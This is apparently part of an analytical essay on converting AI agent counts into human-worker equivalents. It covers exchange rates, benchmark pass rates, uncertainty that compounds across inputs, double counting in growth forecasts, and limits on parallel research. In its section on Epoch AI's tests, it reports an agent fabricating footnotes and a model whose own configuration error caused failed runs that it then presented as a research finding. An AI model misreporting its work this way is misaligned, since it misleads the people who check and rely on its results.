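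These figures measure time at work, but an agent can produce much more or much less in an hour than a person can. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second writes 180,000 an hour. If it needs as many tokens as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks, it would complete 0.18 to 1.8 hours of human software work each hour. Running nonstop, it would be worth 0.76 to 7.6 employees.

| Agents | Hours alone (× 4.2) | 1 million tokens per human hour (× 0.76) | 100,000 tokens per human hour (× 7.6) |
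|---|---|---|---|
| 33 million | 140 million | 25 million | 250 million |
| 171 million | 720 million | 130 million | 1.3 billion |

The hours figure falls inside the range for software, but nothing in the method guarantees that it would for other work.

The factor of 4.2 also assumes that an agent has work to do 24 hours a day, seven days a week. Applying it to Anthropic's 30,000 running agents would give 126,000 full-time equivalents. If every agent spent 80% of its time waiting for a reply, as Anthropic's interactive sessions do, the figure would be about 25,000.

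The two Epoch AI estimates are hard to compare because they treat the working week differently and count different things. The 2025 calculation divides each day's tokens by one person's daily total, so its 7 million people work seven days a week. With a five-day week, the same output would take 1.4 times as many people, or 9.8 million, which is about 20 workers per H100-equivalent. The 2026 estimate implies between 1.4 and 7 workers per H100-equivalent, if the world's stock reaches roughly 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. The ratio is lower because the later estimate covers larger models with long sessions and counts their hours instead of their tokens, not because workers became less productive. A graph joining the two estimates would therefore mix a change of method with real growth.

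### What "equivalent" leaves out

Epoch AI limits its comparison to tasks that AI can do, so the 7 million does not mean that OpenAI could fill 7 million jobs. Even on those tasks, some output is unusable, people spend time checking it, and agents sit idle when nobody has work for them. A rough correction is

$$W_{\text{net}} = W \times u \times (p - r)$$

W is the number of full-time equivalents before any correction, u is the share of time the agents have work, and p is the share of their output that passes inspection. The ratio r is the time a person spends checking each piece of output divided by the time the task would take without AI. The formula assumes that the checker catches every failure and that a person then does the failed task from scratch.

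By hours, 1,000 agents running nonstop count as 4,200 full-time equivalents, or 2,100 if they have work half the time. The table shows how many of those 2,100 remain after accounting for failures and checking, assuming an agent attempts as much work in an hour as a person.

| Output that passes | Checking takes 5% of the task time | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,785 | 1,680 | 1,260 |
| 60% | 1,155 | 1,050 | 630 |
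| 16% | 231 | 126 | −294 |

A negative figure means the company would get more done without the agents. The company would then stop giving them that kind of task, so the right value of p is the pass rate on work people actually delegate.

A count based on tokens needs a smaller correction because idle agents generate no tokens, but it still includes tokens spent on failed attempts. If a quarter of GPT-5's attempts at METR's tasks failed, the range of 2.4 to 24 million workers would fall to 1.8 to 18 million, before subtracting any time for checking.

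### Tests on real work

The pass rate in published tests ranges from near zero to about the level of a human expert. The most favorable evidence comes from GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reports that it tests models on what OpenAI calls "authentic work deliverables", including legal briefs, engineering blueprints and nursing care plans. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 had reached parity with industry experts by February 2026, which makes "equivalent" close to literally true on those tasks.

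The same model completed only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a test of paid freelance work by Scale Labs and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes how the developers collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers on the marketplace Upwork and kept 240. Each includes the client's brief, the input files and a paid professional's finished work. The professionals took a mean of 28.9 hours per project and a median of 11.5. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the professional's.

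The best agent completed 2.5% of projects when the index launched. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that in mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. Fable 5 had earlier scored 16.1%, but on only 218 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the testers had finished. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, Fable 5 would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all the remaining projects.

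Some of the rise may come from better conditions for the agents. In the newer tests, a second agent criticized each piece of work and sent it back for revision, and each project had a budget of up to $50, or $150 for Fable 5. If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 on every project, each accepted project would have cost $150 / 0.158 = $949, while the human professional cost $633 on average. The true cost was lower, since the testers set the budget so that most projects would finish within it. Even so, the gap between AI and human costs is far from that in Epoch AI's example, where an hour of debugging costs $50 to $100 with a software engineer and $1 to $10 with GPT-5.

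The difference between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index probably comes from the kind of work. In Epoch AI's February article, Anson Ho argues that benchmarks tend to use clean, self-contained tasks because testers can grade them quickly. Many Remote Labor Index projects require an agent to operate graphical software for 3D models, architecture or video, which is a known weakness. Ho reports that METR's time horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than its headline figures. The index may therefore understate what agents can do at a law firm or a software company. But it also leaves out projects that require direct contact with the client, where agents might do worse.

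Its results raise a deeper problem for any exchange rate based on human hours. The models were no less likely to succeed on the projects that take a professional longer. Current models can finish in minutes some coding or digital art that would take a person hours, but they cannot reliably transcribe music, which a professional can sometimes do quickly. A single average therefore hides the fact that two tasks that each take a person an hour can correspond to very different amounts of AI work.

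The tests also show why checking takes time. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and unfinished. A reviewer had to open the 3D file to notice. The Center for AI Safety also tried an automated judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the human judges' 6.3%, but still ranked the AI models in roughly the right order. An analyst could use such a judge to compare AI models, but a worker count based on its pass rates would be far too high.

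### Epoch AI's tests on its own jobs

Epoch AI has also tried to replace its own staff with AI agents. In February 2026, Ho gave agents three tasks from his work, and they did none of them well enough. One agent built a working copy of an interactive economic model, but its predictions differed greatly from the original's. Another wrote an article, but even after giving the agent about forty comments, Ho would rather have rewritten it from scratch. A third made up the footnotes when copying a finished article to a newsletter site.

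The October round was more systematic. Stewart describes 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data center research, and experiment design. Each of the six models had about the same background information as a new employee, one attempt per task, and no human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

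Neither model is equivalent to 0.65 of an employee. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it. The models may also have met mostly the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Correcting that requires someone who understands the experiment, and could take longer than correcting a typo in an otherwise good report.

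The November 2026 round, which Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, included newer models but did not change the conclusion.

These tests tend by design to make AI look less useful than it is. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers keep removing the tasks that AI has learned to do, the remaining ones will always look hard to automate, even as AI does more work in the office. Allowing only one attempt is also stricter than the practice in most workplaces, where a colleague would comment on a draft.

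Results were similar in a separate test of knowledge work outside Epoch. Claude Fable 5 did best on the test's 91 tasks but fully solved only 3%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Weaker models tended to miss files or produce unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that a reader could find only by combining several sources. Better models may therefore fail less often but in ways that are harder to detect, so an analyst should not assume that r falls as p rises.

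### A bound that gains meaning with coverage

Epoch AI defends its estimate by arguing that the number will mean more as AI becomes able to do more kinds of work. Suppose AI can do a fifth of the tasks in a typical office job, measured by working time. Seven million digital workers could then take over that fifth in 35 million jobs, but could not do any of those jobs completely. If AI could do half the tasks, they could cover half of 14 million jobs. Seven million digital workers would correspond to 7 million whole jobs only if AI could do every task.

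Jobs also change as AI takes over parts of them. In Ho's example, if AI prepared better podcast questions than Epoch's staff, the staff's work would shift to asking good follow-up questions during the recording. The share of a job that AI can do may therefore rise more slowly than AI's success on a fixed list of tasks.

Epoch AI expects its method to give a lower bound on AI's economic impact once AI can do most human work, since AI will also do things that no person can. For now, the 7 million figure is closer to an upper bound on the labor that the same hardware could replace, because failures and checking reduce that amount. The figure is not a strict bound in either direction, as the exchange rate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

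The estimate is still precise enough to answer some questions. The world's working population is more than a hundred times larger than 7 million, so Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI's 2025 hardware could not have driven explosive economic growth, even with AI that fully replaced people. That conclusion is less certain at the top of the interval, which is 300 million digital workers, or nearly the population of the US.

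Even the bottom of the interval, 400,000 digital workers, is large for AI research. It is 40 times the combined staff of the leading AI companies, which Epoch AI puts at about 10,000. After correcting for failures and checking, the AI workforce would still match the human one if p exceeded r by only 2.5 percentage points. This applies only to research tasks that AI can do, and in Epoch's October tests the models fell short on designing informative experiments and interpreting the results.

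## How uncertainty reaches headline figures and forecasts

Epoch AI's 90% interval for the number of digital workers that OpenAI could run in 2025 runs from 400,000 to about 300 million. The top is 750 times the bottom, although Epoch AI put most of the inputs within a sixfold range. The calculation multiplies the inputs together, so moderate errors in them compound into a very large error in the total. A forecast also multiplies by a growth rate for every year it covers, so errors in those rates compound too.

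### How the errors multiply

To get its number of workers, Epoch AI multiplied OpenAI's chips by the share of peak speed that they reach, then divided by the operations GPT-5 needs per token and by the tokens that match a person's working day. Each of these four inputs has a range. Suppose that each is a 90% range, that the errors are independent, and that an input is as likely to be too high by some factor as too low by the same factor. If F is the top of the result's 90% range divided by the bottom, then

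$$\ln F = \sqrt{(\ln 1.75)^2 + (\ln 6)^2 + (\ln 6)^2 + (\ln 33.3)^2} = 4.36, \quad F = 78$$

The numbers in brackets are the top of each input's range divided by the bottom.

| Input | Range | Top ÷ bottom | Share of the variance | F if this input were exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip stock (H100-equivalents) | 0.8 to 1.4 million | 1.75 | 1.6% | 76 |
| Utilisation | 5% to 30% | 6 | 16.9% | 53 |
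| Operations per token | 100 to 600 billion | 6 | 16.9% | 53 |
| Tokens per workday | 240,000 to 8 million | 33.3 | 64.6% | 13 |

Multiplying the four ratios gives a 2,100-fold range, but every input would have to be at an extreme at the same time, which is unlikely if the errors are independent. The last column shows which measurements would narrow the range. If OpenAI published its exact number of chips, the range would shrink only from 78-fold to 76-fold. An exact figure for the tokens in a human workday would shrink it to 13-fold.

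A 78-fold range centred on Epoch AI's median of 7 million would run from 0.8 million to 62 million workers. The published interval is wider in both directions. Setting all four inputs to the ends of their ranges that give the fewest workers yields about 620,000, so the published lower end of 400,000 must allow for values outside these ranges or for errors elsewhere. Such errors could come from Epoch AI's estimate of the share of chips that serve users or its assumption that newer chips run GPT-5 in a 4-bit format. Its second estimate of OpenAI's daily tokens, which is based on usage, also depends on a guess about message length.

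The exchange rate, in tokens per workday, probably adds the most uncertainty. Epoch AI combined the thinking-speed rate with the rate from METR's software tasks because it did not want to rely too heavily on either, and a mixture of two estimates that disagree is usually wider than each of them. At the thinking-speed rate, 72 trillion tokens a day would give 300 million workers, the upper end of the estimate. If only the exchange rate were widened, it would have to span about 440-fold to produce a 750-fold interval. A span that wide may be reasonable, since a day of translation might take GPT-5 a few thousand tokens and a day of debugging several million.

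The formula is for independent errors, but some of the errors are probably correlated. Long sessions tend to lower utilisation and may also go with more tokens per task. Both effects reduce the number of workers, so the errors reinforce each other. With a correlation of −0.5 between utilisation and tokens per workday, F rises from 78 to 153. A larger model needs more operations per token but may need fewer tokens to finish a task, so errors in those two inputs can offset each other. If only those two inputs were correlated, at −0.5, F would fall to 35.

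An error that two estimates share distorts a comparison between them less than it distorts the estimates themselves. If the exchange rate is ten times too high, it is wrong by the same factor for Google and OpenAI, so the ratio between their workforces is still right. The same goes for year-to-year growth, provided the new model uses tokens in much the same way as the old one.

With an interval this wide, the median and the mean differ greatly. If the distribution were symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, a 750-fold interval around a median of 7 million would imply a mean of about 53 million. The median is the better rough estimate of the number of workers, but calculating expected revenue or electricity use requires the mean.

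### What a headline should report

To interpret a weighted count, a reader needs to know its unit, reference model, date, interval and largest source of error. "OpenAI could deploy 7 million digital workers" gives only the unit, and gives it vaguely. A fuller version would be: "In October 2025, OpenAI had enough chips to match about 7 million people on tasks that GPT-5 could already do (90% interval 400,000 to 300 million). The largest source of error is how many tokens equal a day of human work." Readers are less likely to mistake this version for a forecast of 7 million lost jobs.

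Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page summarises the estimate for 2027 in one line, as 33 to 171 million concurrent agents on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones. The line includes the unit, the date, the kind of model and a range, but omits how likely the true figure is to fall within the range and which input could affect the estimate most.

| | OpenAI's digital workers | Anthropic's research agents | Agents on chips shipped through 2027 |
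|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Human-equivalent workers | Running agents | Agents that could run at once |
| Reference model | GPT-5 | None | Frontier models as a class |
| Date | October 2025 | August 2026 | End of 2027 |
| Interval | 400,000 to 300 million (90%) | None | 33 to 171 million |
| Likely largest source of error | Tokens per workday | What counts as an agent | Hardware needed per agent |

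Anthropic's figure of 30,000 agents is a raw count, so it needs a reference model only when someone compares it with another year's figure. Anthropic would then have to say which models the agents were running.

A figure should have no more digits than its error supports. When the top of the interval is 78 or 750 times the bottom, "about 7 million" is as precise as the figure can be, and "6.9 million" would mislead. Publishers of a weighted count should also print the raw count next to it.

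### Splitting growth into three parts

A forecast of the weighted workforce has to predict three things, and the growth of the total is their product:

$$\frac{W_1}{W_0} = g_{\text{chips}} \times g_{\text{efficiency}} \times g_{\text{capability}}$$

The first factor is growth in the computing available for running agents. The second is growth in the number of instances each unit of computing can run, and the third is growth in the average instance's capability weight. The last two trade off, because a developer can use the same software improvement to run more instances or better ones.

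Suppose a company's computing grows 2.6-fold in a year, as the world's chip stock did in the year to mid-2026, and better software cuts the computing needed for a given result to a third.

| What the company does with the improvement | Chips | Instances per unit of computing | Weight per instance | Growth of the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a model of the same ability | 2.6 | 3 | 1 | 7.8 |
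| Runs a better model that needs as much computing as the old one did | 2.6 | 1 | w | 2.6w |
| Runs a much better model that needs three times as much | 2.6 | 1/3 | w | 0.87w |

The second option beats the first if the better model is worth more than 3 of the old one. The third needs a weight above 9. Forecasters who multiply 2.6 by 3 and then by a weight for the best new model assume that this model is also three times cheaper to run than its predecessor. That can happen, but they need evidence for it.

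### Counting the same gain twice

The most common double-counting error is multiplying growth in chips by the fall in prices. Prices fall partly because hardware gets cheaper, and a chip count in H100-equivalents already includes better hardware.

For example, suppose a company doubles its spending in a year, and a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing as the year before, so its computing grows 2.6-fold. If the price of a fixed result falls 13-fold over the same year, which is the average that Epoch AI reports, the company can buy 2 × 13 = 26 times as much work. A forecaster who multiplies the growth in computing by the fall in price gets 2.6 × 13 ≈ 34, which counts the 1.3-fold hardware gain twice. After three years of this, the forecast is 1.3³, or about 2.2, times the correct figure.

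Growth in spending is correctly paired with the fall in price, and growth in chips with the improvement in software alone, which Gundlach and colleagues put at about 3-fold a year for open models. These pairings give 26 and 7.8 here. The two results would match if the studies agreed, but 3 × 1.3 is only 3.9, far below 13. Falling profit margins and the choice of benchmarks may explain some of the remaining gap.

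*Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* splits growth in computing of about 4.5-fold a year into 3-fold from spending and 1.5-fold from hardware, and uses only the growth in spending to project a budget in dollars. All other progress, including in hardware, therefore has to be counted in the cost of an AI expert relative to a human one. The projection starts from 20,000 human equivalents and reaches a million in one year if progress is 50-fold. The essay's evidence on efficiency is a comparison of GPT-4 with the much cheaper GPT-4o mini, which implies a gain of about 20-fold a year. The pair was selected, by the essay's own account, because the improvement was striking.

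A forecaster can also count capability twice by using the same fall in the price of a given result to raise both the number of agents and the weight of each.

### What three years do to a growth rate

With everything else equal, a weight that grows 3-fold a year, matching the software gain above, soon gives a very different forecast from one that grows 13-fold a year, matching the fall in prices above.

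| Years ahead | Weight growing 3-fold a year | Weight growing 13-fold a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 13 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 9 | 169 | 19 |
| 3 | 27 | 2,197 | 81 |

If a company starts with a million agents and the number grows 2.6-fold a year, after three years it has the equivalent of 475 million of its original agents at the lower rate and 39 billion, several times the world's population, at the higher rate.

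The gap grows so fast because an error in the growth rate repeats every year in the same direction. If each year's growth were an independent draw from the range of 3 to 13, high and low years would partly cancel, and the three-year range would be about 13-fold instead of 81-fold. A forecast must also account for error in the starting point, which for OpenAI's workforce is a 78-fold range. If the errors in growth and starting point are independent, the 81-fold and 78-fold ranges combine to about 490-fold.

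Weights from benchmarks can diverge even more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes a capability-adjusted count of AI researchers,

$$N = K \times C^{\gamma}$$

where K is the computing that runs them and C is e raised to the power of their score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The exponent γ says how much capability is worth compared with quantity, and the paper derives a value of 0.15 to 0.3 from older studies of how well extra inference can replace extra training. One index point therefore multiplies the value of the same computing by 1.16 to 1.35. The best score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so the yearly growth in the weight would be between 8-fold and 67-fold. After three years the two ends would differ by a factor of more than 500. The paper itself calls the estimates of γ out of date and notes that they combine two studies of different tasks and models.

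Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, measured which input contributes most to the uncertainty of one such forecast, of whether AI research could keep accelerating with no additional chips or human researchers. Tadepalli drew six uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and research kept accelerating in 49% of draws. Knowing the yearly gain in efficiency exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty. Knowing all five other inputs exactly would remove only 24%, and the remainder comes from how the inputs combine. Research kept accelerating in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency gains, and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

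The range for that input was 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because the input ranges reflect only how far published estimates disagree.

This model also has a shared input, growth in research staff. Sustained acceleration requires two ratios to exceed one, and this growth is the denominator of both, so the two conditions tend to hold or fail together. The shared input makes little difference to the result here. One condition holds in 56% of draws and the other in 85%, so if they were independent, both would hold in about 48% of draws, close to the 49% in the simulation.

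### Two forecasts and where they put capability

Dean's *Compute Forecast* is a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. The supplement projects that by the end of that year the leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed.

The hardware part of this forecast multiplies three growth rates. Chips become 1.35 times as efficient each year and makers produce 1.65 times as many, so the world's stock of computing power grows about 2.25-fold a year. The leading company's share of that stock grows 1.5-fold a year, so its own computing power grows 3.4-fold. The hardware projection has held up well so far. Dean expected 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2027, and extending Epoch AI's later figures gives 101 million, although the two measure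 a chip's performance slightly differently.

The rest is much less certain. The number of copies is proportional to the 6%, which comes from a part of the forecast that Dean labels "a best guess not an informed forecast". Dean's detailed table also has smaller numbers than the summary, with 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second in the last quarter of 2027. The summary's million copies at 50 times human speed would produce 2.6 times as many tokens. Perhaps the table shows an average for the quarter and the summary shows the level at the end of the quarter.

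The count also depends on how fast each copy runs. In Dean's calculation, a thousand of the company's specialised chips could run either 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second or 1,000 copies at 1,350. To compare the headline with a human workforce, we could multiply a million copies by 50 for speed and by 4.2 for working around the clock, which gives 210 million full-time workers. This figure assumes each copy is only as able as a person.

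Dean reports capability in separate rows from the count. During 2027 the AI goes from a superhuman coder to a superintelligence, and its effect on the pace of AI research rises from 4-fold to 2,000-fold, while total tokens per second grow only 3.7-fold. A reader who doesn't believe the 2,000-fold figure can ignore it and keep most of the count. But the count still depends partly on capability, because Dean assumes that the AIs improve the algorithms so quickly that the model shrinks from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion while becoming more capable. If the algorithms improve more slowly, the same chips will run fewer copies.

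In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) forecast growth in the number of AI copies rather than the number itself. They estimate that each year the cost of running a model of fixed ability falls 10-fold and computing power for inference grows 2.5-fold, so the "AI population" could grow 25-fold a year. A further 3-fold gain from improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting and tool use, raises this to 75-fold.

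The factor of 10 comes from the price of matching GPT-3.5 on a general knowledge test, which they say fell 500-fold in under three years. The factor of 2.5 measures growth in physical computing, so this forecast contains the double counting described above. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the yearly improvement in computing per dollar at 1.35-fold. Dividing by 1.35 lowers the population's growth from 25-fold to 18.5-fold.

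They also offer a theoretical reason for the 10, which is weaker than the price data. Effective training compute grows about 10-fold a year, and they assume that doubling it roughly halves the cost of running a model of fixed ability. An experiment with a board game supports this. But in one of their notes, they derive a different rule for language models, in which halving the running cost takes four times as much effective training compute. Under that rule, 10 times the effective training compute makes a model only √10, or about 3.2, times cheaper to run.

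| Version of the estimate | Gain in running efficiency | Growth in inference compute | Population growth per year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With gains after training | 30 | 2.5 | 75 | 422,000-fold |
| Main estimate | 10 | 2.5 | 25 | 15,600-fold |
| Without cheaper hardware | 7.4 | 2.5 | 18.5 | 6,400-fold |
| With the square-root rule | 3.2 | 2.5 | 7.9 | 490-fold |

The last row agrees with the software gain that Gundlach and colleagues found, while Epoch AI's 13-fold fall in prices is closer to the main estimate, even after removing the effect of hardware. The top row is the hardest to defend because at least part of the extra factor of 3 is probably already counted in the 10. A price at a fixed test score already reflects any later tuning that helped a cheap model reach that score.

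None of these figures include gains from smarter models. MacAskill and Moorhouse hold capability fixed, then argue that true growth in AI research effort would be faster because developers could choose better models instead of more copies, but they do not estimate how much faster. They also calculate that AI research effort is growing 600 times as fast as human research effort. This comparison is uneven because it includes better hardware and software for AI but counts only the number of human researchers, whose tools also improve.

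| Estimate | What it counts | Where capability goes |
|---|---|---|
| Dean | Copies, at a stated speed | In separate rows |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Growth in copies of fixed ability | Outside the figure, as a reason it may be too low |
| Epoch AI, for OpenAI in 2025 | Human-equivalent workers | In the count, through tokens per workday |
| *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* | Equivalents of top human experts | In the count, through cost relative to an expert |
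| *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* | Capability-adjusted researchers | In the count, through the exponent γ |

Comparing Dean's million copies with a million of Epoch AI's workers would therefore mean comparing a raw count with a capability-weighted one. Multiplying Epoch AI's figure by a capability weight would count capability twice.

### Why more workers may not produce proportionally more

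Even a correct weighted count may be a poor guide to output. If the work consists of separate tasks, such as answering customers' emails, twice as many agents can do twice as much. Research is different, as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Two teams that make the same discovery add hardly more than one would.

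Economists usually describe research with a production function of this form:

$$\dot{A} = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

A is the level of technology, Ȧ is how fast it improves, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as much effort speeds up progress tenfold. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

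In this formula, enough researchers can make progress as fast as anyone likes. Trammell considers that implausible. However many engineers join a robot factory today, they will not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, build them and test them, probably over several rounds. Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology", meaning the tools and methods for dividing up work and putting the results back together. Effective research effort is the smaller of the effort available, R, and the amount that this technology can absorb, P:

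$$R_{\text{eff}} = \min(R, P)$$

The next table applies both formulas to an invented workforce that starts at 10,000 AI researchers and grows while the level of technology stays the same. In the last column, the available tools can coordinate at most 50,000 researchers.

| Weighted workforce | Speed of progress if proportional | With λ = 0.5 | With λ = 0.5 and a ceiling of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
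| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 200,000 | 20 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 2.2 |

The ceiling, P, can rise, and the forecast depends on how fast it does. If P grows at least as quickly as the workforce, the usual forecasts hold. If it grows more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but later. If it grows just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research could raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising.

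One reason for a ceiling is that some steps must wait for others. A training run consists partly of calculations that need earlier results, and extra chips allow more runs side by side without making each one shorter. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) connects limits of this kind to older rules from computing. Amdahl's law gives the greatest possible speed-up from n workers when a share s of the work has to happen in sequence:

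$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{s + (1 - s)/n}$$

If 5% of a project is sequential, 100 agents finish it 17 times as fast as one, and 1,000 agents only 20 times as fast. Under Brooks's law, communication also grows with the square of a team's size. Ten agents form 45 pairs that may need to exchange information, and 1,000 agents form 499,500. The counterargument, Gustafson's law, is that people with more computing power often take on a bigger problem instead of finishing the old one sooner, and the parallel part of the work then grows with the number of workers.

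Tasks that AI cannot do set another limit. Tadepalli objects to the usual production function because it implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Under that function, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, research consists of many complementary tasks, and AI can do only a share of them. This table applies the model's formula with its central value for the elasticity of substitution, 0.61, which measures how easily one task can make up for another. Research capacity is 1 when people work without AI.

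| AI researchers per human researcher | Capacity if AI can do half the tasks | Capacity if AI can do 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 11 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 68 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 207 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 366 |

When AI can do half the tasks, going from 10 AI researchers per person to 1,000 raises capacity by only about a third. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the ceiling on capacity is 62 times higher. These figures depend heavily on the elasticity, which the paper varies between 0 and 0.83. With half the tasks automated, the ceiling is 2 at an elasticity of 0 and 59 at 0.83, instead of 5.9.

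Research also needs chips for experiments, which adding AI researchers does not provide. Dean therefore limits running the AIs to 6% of the leading company's computing and gives 35% to their experiments by the end of 2027. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats experiments, human researchers and AI researchers as separate inputs, and calculates that each new index point must add about 15% to research effort for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Staff at Anthropic reported that AI had made them four times as productive over a period in which the company's models gained about 16 points. That is a productivity gain of 9% per point, and the paper considers even the reported fourfold gain an overestimate.

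In the same model, the research effort that one point adds is γ multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers. To meet the threshold, that share would have to be about half the budget if γ is 0.3, and all of it if γ is 0.15. No laboratory publishes the share, though OpenAI reported that the part of its research computing used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

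There are also serious arguments against these limits. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of the economists behind the 15% threshold called their calibration "very loose", said they did not find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Trammell agrees that AI agents may be far easier to coordinate than people, because new instances can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. This could raise the ceiling a great deal in one step. Each instance may also become a better researcher, which would speed up progress without increasing the number of instances. However, copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots, so a thousand of them may explore fewer ideas than a thousand people would.

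Researchers have barely measured where the ceiling is. Trammell suggests giving groups of increasing size the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. The results would show the group size at which extra agents begin to duplicate each other's work, and how far that size shifts with better coordination tools.
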